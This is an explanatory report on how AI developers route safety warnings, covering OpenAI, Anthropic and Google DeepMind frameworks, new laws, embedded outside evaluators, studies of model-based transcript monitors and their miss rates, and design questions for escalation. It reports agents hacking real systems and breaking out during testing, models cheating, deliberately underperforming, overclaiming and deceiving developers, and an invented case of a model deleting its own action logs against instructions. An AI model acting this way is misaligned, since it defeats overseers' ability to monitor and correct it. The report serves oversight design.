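All eight cases ended badly, which is a serious problem for anyone drawing lessons from them. Imagine 1,000 projects, ten of which end in disaster. Staff raised a warning that was ignored in all ten, but also in 495 of the 990 that ended safely. A project with an ignored warning therefore has about a 2% chance of disaster, compared with 1% for projects in general. An investigator who reads only the files on the ten disasters will find an ignored warning every time and may conclude that ignoring warnings leads to disaster.

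Someone who dismisses every warning will therefore be right most of the time. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and reportedly said he had been wrong only twice.

Successes are also harder to find than failures. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Book Review* (2008) points out that if the police had arrested the September 11 hijackers months earlier, most people would never have noted it as a victory for intelligence. If defenders heed a warning and the attacker calls off the attack because they are ready, the analysts who predicted it can even appear to have been wrong.

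Such apparent mistakes can make later warnings less persuasive. Israel's military command put the chance of an attack higher in May 1973 than in October. No attack came in May, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility in arguments with his intelligence officers. Betts reports, citing another scholar, that Elazar could not persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right.

Some of the cases include a count of harmless warnings, such as NASA's earlier foam losses and the 85 closest encounters at Reagan National, but the risk can be high even if no disaster has occurred.

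In the three OpenAI cases, nobody outside the company knows how many updates have made testers uneasy, how many disturbing accounts reviewers saw in June 2025 or how many network alerts turned out to be harmless. Sabin (2026) notes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during testing. This shows that OpenAI's incident was not isolated, but it doesn't show how often the early signs turn out to be false alarms.

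The eight cases also leave out dangers that people noticed but never wrote down, because official investigators work from records. Not writing down a known danger may be the most common failure.

### Comparing failures with successes

A few scholars have studied warnings that people heeded. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Dahl compared intelligence failures with successes and found that success depended on precise, tactical intelligence and on decision makers who were willing to listen. He rejected the usual view that warnings get lost in noise or that officials fail to "connect the dots".

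The Battle of Midway in June 1942 is the standard example of a warning that was heeded. Six months after Pearl Harbor, the US Navy learned from intercepted messages that Japan was going to attack Midway, and it ambushed the attacking fleet. Wirtz (2025), in *The Battle of Midway*, argues that scholars have paid too little attention to the people who received this intelligence, understood it and acted on it effectively. Midway is an imperfect comparison with Pearl Harbor, even though the navy and the enemy were the same, because by June 1942 the two countries were at war and no American commander needed persuading that Japan would attack.

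Vagueness explains some of the eight cases. The Phoenix memo named no plot, OpenAI's testers could not say exactly what bothered them, and the reviewers in June 2025 had no date or target. A little more work might have made each warning specific enough for a decision maker to act on. Vagueness does not explain the mortgage reviews, because Clayton named the individual loans that had failed.

Dahl's other condition, a willing listener, is harder to test. If the only evidence that officials were receptive is that they acted, the explanation is circular. The best comparisons are therefore those in which the same kind of reader responded differently when something else changed. The eight cases contain two such comparisons. FISA warrants moved faster after the publicized arrest of December 1999, and Clayton's clients were stricter about legal faults, for which they could be liable, than about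 breaches of lending rules. Neither is a controlled experiment, but in both, readers took warnings more seriously when ignoring them was riskier.

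## How AI developers route evaluation findings now

In most of the eight cases, investigators had to work out afterward how a warning was supposed to travel. The largest AI developers have published their routes for warnings in advance, at least in outline. Each has a safety framework, a document listing the dangerous abilities the developer tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. These frameworks began as voluntary promises. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organization GovAI, notes that they later served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

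### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of AI ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and improving AI itself. The current version dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 OpenAI still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, testers write up a model's results in a capabilities report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from several departments, judges whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of ability and reviews the safeguards. The group can recommend approving the release, running more tests or adding protections, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the final decision. A board committee can ask for reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Employees who think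 the company is breaking the framework can use its policy for raising concerns.

The board of OpenAI's nonprofit has limited independence from the company it controls. Nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website run by critics. Most of the people who could reverse a profitable release therefore also have duties to investors.

This route probably would not have carried any of the three OpenAI warnings described earlier. It gives a high score on a weapons test a clear path to the chief executive, but has no such path for something odd that an engineer notices. Sycophancy is not one of the three tracked abilities, and the Tumbler Ridge account raised a question about a user rather than a model. The message board appeared while models were still in training, and the framework requires safeguards during development only for models at the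 Critical level. For models at the High level, it requires them before release. After the July breach, OpenAI planned a separate procedure for misaligned models.

### Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its route in more detail in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on July 8. Under the policy, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its specialists assess the risks and write a draft, which other employees and usually some outsiders criticize. The report and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or release can go ahead.

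They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the directors. The board and the trust normally see all this only after the decision. They must approve the report only if a major part of Anthropic's case for going ahead is that its models add little to the risk other companies already create.

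Anthropic's directors get the criticism along with the report, which is a good precaution. Columbia's managers, by contrast, heard a brief oral summary of the engineers' analysis. But the directors also have a lot to read, since the misalignment section alone of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is more than 60 pages long.

At least 200 Anthropic employees see the complete report, and everyone with regular clearance sees a version with few deletions. An employee can report a possible breach of the policy anonymously and choose who receives the complaint. The choices include at least one executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, write down what it finds and update the board every quarter. Anthropic (2026) also added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

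However, the channel is for breaches of the policy. An employee who believes a model is dangerous even though Anthropic is following its policy has to make the case elsewhere, such as in comments on a draft Risk Report. The FAA had a similar gap at Reagan National, where reviewers checked close calls mainly for broken rules.

Anthropic also promises less in response to a bad finding than it once did. GovAI notes that in the first version of the policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to reach a new level of danger and the matching safeguards were not ready. Since February 2026 it has treated many of the strongest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It argues that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. That worry is reasonable, but the change gives executives more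 discretion over how to respond to a bad result.

The reports can also be slow. Each covers models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic began using a model internally the day after that date and published its next report six months after the previous one, the public could wait almost seven months for an assessment. When Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has to publish an analysis within 30 days, but that period starts only when it makes the determination.

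### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, uses "alert thresholds", test results meant to give notice before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Under the previous version, from February 2025, one or more of three internal councils review and approve a plan for responding to an alert. The September version added a formal safety review before some large internal uses of a model, as well as before release. Neither version explains what the directors of Google's parent company see or how an employee can object.

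Meta's February 2025 framework gave the release decision to an unnamed leadership team, which could approve the release, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. In its August 2025 framework, xAI planned to give each risk an "owner" inside the company and mentioned protections for employees who took concerns to government agencies. Neither company described what its board would see.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
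|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the finding? | Internal evaluation teams | Internal specialists | Internal evaluation teams |
| Who reviews it? | Safety Advisory Group | Other staff, usually some outsiders | One or more internal councils |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or an appointee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Councils approve the response plan; who has the last word on release is not disclosed |
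| What does the board see? | Whatever its safety committee asks for; regular contents not disclosed | The report, the decision and internal criticism, normally after the decision | Not disclosed |
| How can staff object? | Policy for raising concerns | Named or anonymous reports of breaches | Not disclosed |
| What does the company publish? | Test results and reasons for release | Risk Reports with some deletions; a safety report with each major model | Safety summaries with new models, longer reports for some |
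| How often do deciders overrule reviewers? | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. They must also give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers. The company must update an employee who files a report every month on its investigation and response. Officers and directors must see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except those in which an employee accuses them.

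The monthly update is close to a recorded reply, but the company does not have to say who made the decision or why. Under such a rule, Richard Bowen would have heard back from Citigroup by early December 2007 instead of in January.

The channel is narrow, though. It is for employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. They can use it to report violations of the law, or a danger that stems from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It would probably not cover an employee worried that a user might attack a school, or a tester who noticed a model behaving slightly oddly.

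SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Most types of incident it covers involve death or injury. One exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which counts only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

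New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and an amended version is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator, but it has no equivalent of California's internal channel.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2, 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a risk report on each of their most capable models and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

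The code also covers whether people use the internal channels. Its signs of a healthy "risk culture" include anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns, and evidence that the company acts on internal reports. Such a survey can reveal a problem without leading to a fix, as happened at Boeing in 2016.

All these reporting deadlines start only when the company learns of an incident, so a 72-hour deadline cannot help much if the people who would file the report are the last to hear. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI's responders had found the message board, but the leaders of incident response did not know about it.

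### Outside testers

For several years, developers have let outsiders test models before release. OpenAI has done so since GPT-4, and its outside tests for GPT-5 covered deception and hacking, among other things. But until recently outsiders often got only the finished model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Delaying the release at that point is expensive, and the developer's own staff may already have been using the model for months. Apollo, which tests models for deception, argues that such late tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident.

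In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic started bringing testers into their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, which will publish its results. Press reports gave different impressions of METR's freedom. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasized that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) emphasized that Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

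METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows that the two reports are compatible. Anthropic could delete any non-public information from the review, but METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended significantly on the deleted information.

METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published this assessment on November 5, almost four months later. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of AI progress. METR may not have influenced this disclosure, because an earlier version of the filing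 had already said that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Anthropic's policy requires outside review when a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the research threshold and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need. But Anthropic based its determination about the threshold on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had said in a safety report on its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model itself had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Anthropic could therefore conclude that it has met the threshold as a company but that no model in its next report has, in which case the requirement might not apply.

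Even a required review may come too late to affect the decision. Anthropic gives reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board, and then asks for public comments within 30 days. The policy says the company will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report.

OpenAI's arrangement is newer. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, which included time to fix problems before findings are published. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with the research organizations METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.

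Delaying publication is normal in computer security because announcing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. Delay makes less sense when the finding is that managers overlooked a warning, since an attacker could hardly use that information.

*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) reports that many safety researchers said the pilot fell far short of the "employee level" access Altman had promised outsiders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it did not meet the promise, but praised the choice of partners and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily. The weakness of voluntary arrangements is that the company can withdraw the access. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes writing embedded evaluators into law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

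### What employees say

OpenAI's route for evaluation findings ends in safety reports, and David Robinson led the work on those reports for 12 launches. He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in the Atlantic on October 3, 2026. He wrote that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushes to its next release too quickly for staff to take proper care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

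According to The News International, Robinson complains about pace and culture but does not accuse OpenAI of suppressing a particular result. He thinks new rules and laws will not be enough, and wants AI companies to have backup systems like those at nuclear plants and busy airports. Reagan National was a busy airport with several layers of protection, but they all depended too heavily on pilots seeing each other.

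Some findings did change OpenAI's decisions. The same article reports that OpenAI had recently cancelled a model because of safety problems found in testing and had stopped training its most advanced models. Both steps came after the Hugging Face incident, so they are better evidence of OpenAI's behavior after a scare than before one.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published in Axios in late November, cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed that the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some employees feared that executives would put profit first, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Readers cannot tell from unnamed sources how common these views are, and worried people have more reason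 than others to talk to a reporter.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if that hurt the company. Six days later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The replies Mills quotes do not address whether executives had answered the worried employees.

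For the most part, the frameworks set out how a report reaches an executive, and the employees are complaining about what executives do next, so both accounts can be accurate.

### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders can see whether a company has a framework and publishes its reports on time, but they can see much less of what happens between a test and a decision. The three main frameworks do not require companies to publish how many concerns employees raise, how many get an answer, or how often executives overrule their reviewers. Anthropic commissions an outside check about once a year, but it covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were sound.

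Published test results may also describe safer conditions than those inside the company. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters in September that "we can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models". *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports Chan's argument that published evaluations may not represent how companies use models internally. Anthropic has acknowledged that when its models hacked three companies during testing, they were running without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions.

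The public will learn little about this from California's new reports, because the law exempts them from public records requests. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized yearly summary of incidents, and the state's attorney general must do the same for reports from employees. Neither summary has to include concerns that employees raised only inside their company.

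## Questions for designing a route inside an AI developer

Suppose an AI developer plans to release a new model in ten days. A contract red-teamer has asked the model to tidy up a test server in 40 separate sessions, and she notices that in two of them it also deleted the log of its own actions. She writes a four-page report and sends it to the red-team lead with both transcripts.

The lead has 31 findings that week. On Tuesday evening he summarizes this one as "occasional over-deletion in clean-up tasks (2 of 40)". On Thursday the project manager reads the list and marks the item as a quality problem to fix after release. Over the weekend the model goes through another round of training, and nobody repeats the test. The following Tuesday the release committee sees a slide reading "red-teaming: no blocking issues", and the developer releases the model that Thursday.

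Three weeks before the red-teamer's test, an engineer in another department had reported gaps in the logs of the same model, which staff were already using. He had attributed the gaps to a full disk.

Nobody in this invented story hides anything or breaks a rule. The developers' published frameworks would not have helped much, because they mostly cover planned tests for a few dangerous abilities. To do better, the company would have to settle about ten questions beforehand, and every answer has drawbacks.

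### Who must read each class of finding, and by when must they reply?

The FBI's computer system alerted only one person to the Phoenix memo. A developer can instead name a reader and a deputy for each class of finding and give them a deadline. The deadline might be half an hour if a model gets past the limits on its machine, and a week if its tone seems odd. Some findings will fit no class, so the company may prefer a small team that reads everything first, though this requires more staff and adds a hand-over. Sending each finding to many people is the easiest to set up, but each reader may leave it to somebody else, as with the CIA's cables about the hijackers.

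Deadlines make overload worse if the company sets them without counting the findings. A reader who spends half an hour on each finding can check 16 in an eight-hour day, so a category with 40 new findings a day needs three readers or a narrower definition. Otherwise staff will meet the deadline by closing findings they have not examined.

### How well do models read transcripts?

People never open most transcripts. A single transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process), according to Transluce, which makes software for analyzing transcripts. Developers therefore have other models read transcripts and flag the suspicious ones, and several groups have measured how well this works.

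METR (2025) collected 10,919 transcripts of software and research tasks in which some agents cheated or deliberately did badly, and tested model readers on the transcripts that people had checked. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on about 5,000 examples from six public datasets. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) used two models to look for faults in the tests themselves, such as an answer left where the agent could read it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) measured how often model readers caught cheating in coding tasks.

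| Study | Real cases caught | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| METR | 80% to 90%, for the best readers | 5%, fixed in advance |
| Quan and colleagues | 25 to 28 percentage points fewer in long, tool-using transcripts than elsewhere, for four of the readers | 2% to 35%, depending on the reader |
| Mohl and colleagues | 17% to 93%, depending on the fault and the reader | 3% to 16% |
| *It's Just a Small Weapon* | 86% of one model's cheats but 61% of another group's, for the same reader | 2%, fixed in advance |

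Even with the best of these readers, people at a large developer would have thousands of false alarms to check. METR considers such readers useful where people have time to check some false alarms.

The drop that Quan and colleagues found is worrying because developers' agents mostly produce long, tool-using transcripts. But the long transcripts in their study also differed from the others in subject and labeling, so length may not have caused the drop. Using two readers helps only a little. When Mohl and colleagues accepted a flag from either model, they caught 75% of the cases in which an agent had access to the answer, compared with 70% for the better model alone, but false flags rose from 16% to 20%. Language may also matter. In Hindi tests described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), two model judges disagreed with human graders in 25% to 52%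 of cases and tended to be more lenient.

Newer models will probably be better at reading transcripts. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) found that a more capable model was better at telling cheating from honest failure. But the agents whose transcripts they read are also becoming more capable.

### Can someone who does not know a finding exists come across it?

The FBI analyst on the Moussaoui case found the Phoenix memo only through a lucky search. In the invented case, the red-teamer's finding and the engineer's bug report belong together, but neither author knows about the other.

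The company could let all technical staff search every finding in full. This would give it the best chance of connecting the two reports but also the greatest risk of leaking something dangerous, such as instructions for a weapon or a way out of the test environment. It could show staff only the titles and let them request the full text, but people rarely ask for a document if they don't know it matters. Or it could restrict access and have a small team compare each new finding with the old ones, though the team may not know enough about logs to see the connection.

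Authors can reduce the risk of leaks by recording what the model did separately from the sensitive details. "The model gave a usable answer to a restricted biology question" is enough for a colleague to spot a pattern, and the biosecurity lead can keep the answer itself. This works less well for hacking, where a description of what the model did may be enough for someone to copy it.

Searching also has to be somebody's job, which it was not when American agencies missed the Christmas Day plot of 2009.

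### Does the raw transcript travel with the summary?

Columbia's managers heard only a brief summary of the engineers' analysis. In the invented case, the term "over-deletion" is accurate but leaves out what the model deleted.

A summary is quick to read, but a decision maker who sees nothing else depends entirely on whoever wrote it. A busy executive who is sent every transcript will read almost none of them. The best compromise is probably a summary that links each claim to the transcript passage supporting it. Software can keep such links automatically, and *Transect* (2026) describes a tool that attaches transcript identifiers to its results. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) recommend making models that read logs cite the relevant passages, because the models sometimes report content that isn't there.

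Some evidence suggests that the original transcripts help. Mohl and colleagues cite a tool that looks for faults in tests. On one set of tests, it found 83.3% of the faults without full transcripts and 91.7% with them. On another set, it had only summaries of the transcripts, and the benefit was inconsistent. An agent's description of its own work is a particularly poor substitute for the transcript. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) analyzed 800 research runs by AI agents and found clear overclaiming in 78.1% of them.

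The company could also have the author approve the summary before it goes to more senior staff, a right that the FBI's Minneapolis office lacked in the Moussaoui case. Approval might add a few hours, and some authors will resist changes that a fair editor would make.

### Must staff show danger, or must the project show safety?

A developer can require worried staff to show that a project is dangerous, or require the project team to show that it is safe. NASA put the burden on the worried engineers once Columbia was in orbit. That rule avoids needless delays, but staff may be unable to get the evidence they need. If the project team has to show safety instead, false alarms will delay its work, and the team may become skilled at writing reassuring documents.

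The rule could also depend on which safeguards are in place. If a company has switched some off because it believes a test is isolated, any real doubt about the isolation should stop the test. In other cases, work could continue while someone investigates.

The delay is easier to judge in numbers. A team that pauses 20 times a year, for four hours each time, loses 80 hours, or a little over three days. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI wrote that its safety work had come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". Pausing a large training run wastes far more computing power than pausing one evaluation, so a company may reasonably want stronger evidence before it pauses a training run.

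### Who may stop a test at night, and on what evidence?

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI's on-call staff decided on June 27, 2026, that the ExploitGym run could continue or only advised that it could. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that they made the decision. The staff may not have been sure whether they were advising or deciding.

A company could let any on-call responder stop a test alone, which is fast but will produce the most mistaken stops. It could instead require a second person to agree, and stop the test anyway if that person doesn't answer within 15 minutes. This protects a junior engineer from taking all the blame but lets the agents run longer. Software can stop a test without waking anyone, but it will sometimes stop the wrong ones, and capable agents may interfere with it.

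The person who decides whether to stop a test needs a short list, written in advance, of evidence that is enough to stop it. The list might include contact between agents that should be working alone, traffic leaving the network, and gaps in the logs. That person should not have to explain why any of these happened before stopping the test.

The responder also needs a working way to halt evaluations. OpenAI is developing tools to find and halt them across the company by type of workload, agent or task. Restarting an evaluation should require approval from someone more senior than stopping it does, because a mistaken restart can let the agents out again, while a mistaken stop only wastes hours.

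### Which findings expire when the model changes?

Boeing did not repeat its safety analysis after strengthening MCAS, and AI models change much faster than airliners. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of one major release roughly every 110 days.

The safest rule is that all test results expire with each new version of the model, but testers might then do little except repeat old tests. It takes less work to list the changes that cancel a result, such as further training, new tools or weaker safeguards, but this rule will miss any change nobody thought to list. A fixed end date is simple to manage, but the model may change the day after the test.

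A passed test should lapse when the model is retrained, because it is weak evidence about the new version. But an alarming finding should stay open until someone has repeated the test on the new version and failed to reproduce the result.

Measurements of model readers also go out of date. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, the reader's hit rate differed by 25 percentage points depending on whose transcripts it read. Dubois and colleagues advise retesting the whole setup whenever the company changes the model that does the reading.

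### How does a tester's impression count against a metric?

Before releasing the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI gave more weight to its metrics than to its testers' unease. Always following the metrics is quick and consistent, but it misses any fault that nobody has thought to measure. Letting any tester block a release would give too much weight to one person's bad mood. A tester's impression could instead trigger a fixed amount of work, such as two days to collect examples and compare the old and new models.

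How much follow-up a tester's hunch deserves depends on how often such hunches turn out to be right. If testers write down their hunches before seeing the scores, the company can later count how many pointed to a real fault. But if managers use the count to rate testers, the testers will keep their weaker hunches to themselves. At a 2024 workshop summarized in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School listed the fear of seeming incompetent or negative among the barriers to raising safety concerns.

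### Is there a route around the project's manager?

During Columbia's flight, Rodney Rocha was unwilling to go over his managers' heads. A company can let staff take concerns to a safety executive who doesn't run the project, as an alternative to their managers, or report them through an anonymous channel. Both routes will attract some grievances and half-checked worries, and it is hard to ask an anonymous author follow-up questions.

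A developer can also employ internal auditors, as Schuett (2023) proposes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. In a common model of corporate risk management, the first of three "lines" is the staff who build the product and manage its risks. The second is specialists who advise and challenge them. The third is internal audit, which reports to the board on whether the other two are working. Auditors would check the route, for instance by picking 30 old findings and tracing what happened to each. They would not usually pass on individual warnings themselves.

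Gomez and colleagues write that auditors can examine the models, the systems around them (such as monitoring), or how the company makes decisions and escalates problems. Auditing the decision-making is the cheapest and least disruptive option, but a company can have good procedures on paper and poor controls. Equifax, a US credit-reporting company, had documented incident-handling policies before its 2017 data breach, but attackers got in through a known vulnerability that it had not patched.

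The same paper favors a chief auditor on the company's staff who can bring in outside specialists. Outsiders add credibility and expertise, and the most sensitive material can stay with employees, but the arrangement takes more coordination. High-risk areas typically get an audit once a year, and even a rapid review can take six to eight weeks, so auditors can't replace someone with the power to stop a test the same day.

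Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on people's ability to spot bad practices. Internal auditors at New Century and Barings reported serious problems to little effect.

### Is every warning closed with a recorded reply?

The NTSB found no reply to the tower controllers' proposals to move Route 4. A developer can require a written reply to every finding. At five minutes each, a thousand replies take about 83 hours. It can require replies only for serious classes of finding, but then whether a warning gets an answer depends on how someone first classified it. Or it can let staff close findings with a code such as "duplicate" or "accepted risk". Codes are quick, but "accepted risk" is of little use to the next reader without a name and a reason.

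Lawyers may object that every written warning is potential evidence against the company, and investigators and plaintiffs do quote internal e-mails at length. If the company sent sensitive findings through its lawyers to try to keep them confidential, fewer engineers would see them, and an ordinary technical report does not generally become privileged just because a lawyer received a copy. Asking staff to raise concerns only in conversation is worse, because the details get lost and everyone who heard the concerns can still testify.

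Careful wording reduces the legal risk. "It deleted its log in 2 of 40 sessions, and I don't know why" is more useful than "this model is out of control", and less damaging in court. A reply that gives reasons can also protect the company. For example, a note of that kind dated June 2025 might now help OpenAI in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits.

### What must leave the company?

Clayton's findings about faulty mortgages never reached the investors who bore the risk. An AI developer can release only what the law requires, which protects its secrets but keeps most near misses private. It can privately warn anyone its models may have harmed as soon as it knows, and publish the details later, which risks embarrassment or a lawsuit. Or it can let outsiders investigate and publish, which takes staff time and gives up some control. Platformer points out that OpenAI published more about the Hugging Face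 incident than it had to, and voluntarily let outside researchers in.

Investigators can leave dangerous details out of a published report if they explain how the omissions affect its conclusions. METR began its report on the incident by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

Companies can also pool reports of their near misses. According to The Decoder, METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 used non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Staff at one company can learn from a joint report that the odd thing they saw has happened elsewhere. Outsiders still can't tell how many incidents the companies left out.

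### The same finding on a stronger route

Suppose the company had settled these questions before the red-teamer's Monday afternoon test.

| Time | Role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 2:10 p.m. | Red-teamer | Files the finding under "interferes with monitoring", links the two passages and adds that she doesn't know why the model did it. |
| 2:15 p.m. | On-call safety engineer | Gets an alert with a four-hour deadline. |
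| 3:30 p.m. | On-call safety engineer | Reads the passages, searches for "missing logs" and finds the old bug report. Suspends the model's internal use on shared servers. |
| 5:00 p.m. | Project manager | Objects that "tidy up" could reasonably include deleting logs. |
| Tuesday, 11:00 a.m. | Evaluation engineer | Finishes 200 new sessions. Told only to tidy up, the model deletes its log in 9 of 100. Told to keep all logs, it deletes its own in 4 of 100. |
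| 3:00 p.m. | Chair of the release committee | Receives one page with the passages, the manager's objection and the new results. |
| Wednesday, noon | Chair of the release committee | Replies in writing that the release must wait until the logs are somewhere the model can't delete them and someone has repeated the test on the final version. |

The finding reaches the chair in about 25 hours, whereas on the weak route it never did. The manager's objection was reasonable and may explain some of the deletions, but not the four that went against clear instructions. The company loses two days of internal use, perhaps three days of staff time and a week on the release date.

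If the model had kept its logs in all 100 sessions with clear instructions, the chair might have closed the finding on Tuesday and kept the release date. The reply should still include the number of sessions, because the true failure rate could be as high as about 3% even with no failures in 100 sessions.

### Planting test findings

A company can test its route by sending planted findings along it. Someone outside the project, such as an internal auditor, mixes reports and transcripts containing a known problem in with the real ones, then records when each person opens, forwards and answers them. OpenAI plans to do something similar for its technical controls, using tripwires and what it calls "automated probers" to check regularly that the controls work. Planted findings would also test the people who receive the alerts.

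Suppose an auditor plants about one a week and has these results after a year:

| Stage | Findings left, of 50 | Lost at this stage | Break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody opened it | 40 | 10 | Nobody looked |
| That person passed it on | 34 | 6 | Not passed on |
| It reached the decision maker with the main fact intact | 19 | 15 | Altered in summary |
| The decision maker sent a recorded reply | 16 | 3 | Received and set aside |

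Only 38% of the 50 planted findings reached the decision maker intact. With a sample this small, the true figure could be anywhere from about a quarter to a half. The summaries account for 15 of the 34 losses, more than any other stage, so they would be worth fixing before the filter. The auditor should also report how long the slowest tenth took, because an average of two days can hide a few findings that took a month.

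Measuring a reader's hit rate with real problems is much harder. Mohl and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate takes about 100 confirmed examples. To find that many, people have to read about 1,000 transcripts if one in ten contains the problem, and about 100,000 if one in 1,000 does.

Testing a route with planted cases can make it look better than it is. METR warns that transcripts from models told to misbehave are often too obvious, so staff or software that catch them may miss subtler ones. Mohl and colleagues used planted faults to develop their readers but left them out of the final measurements. Old findings with the names and dates changed are probably more realistic. Some planted cases should be harmless, to check that the route doesn't escalate everything and overwhelm decision makers.

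The main danger of planting test findings is that someone dismisses a real warning as a test. Staff should know that some findings are planted and treat every finding as real. The auditor has to be reachable at any hour to identify a planted finding before anyone halts an expensive run or calls the police. Afterward, the auditor has to remove the planted findings from the safety records.

Managers should use the results to repair the route, not to set bonuses. At the National Academies workshop, Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, warned that rewarding people for being accident-free can lead them not to report accidents. A red team whose manager earns a bonus for few findings has the same reason not to report problems.
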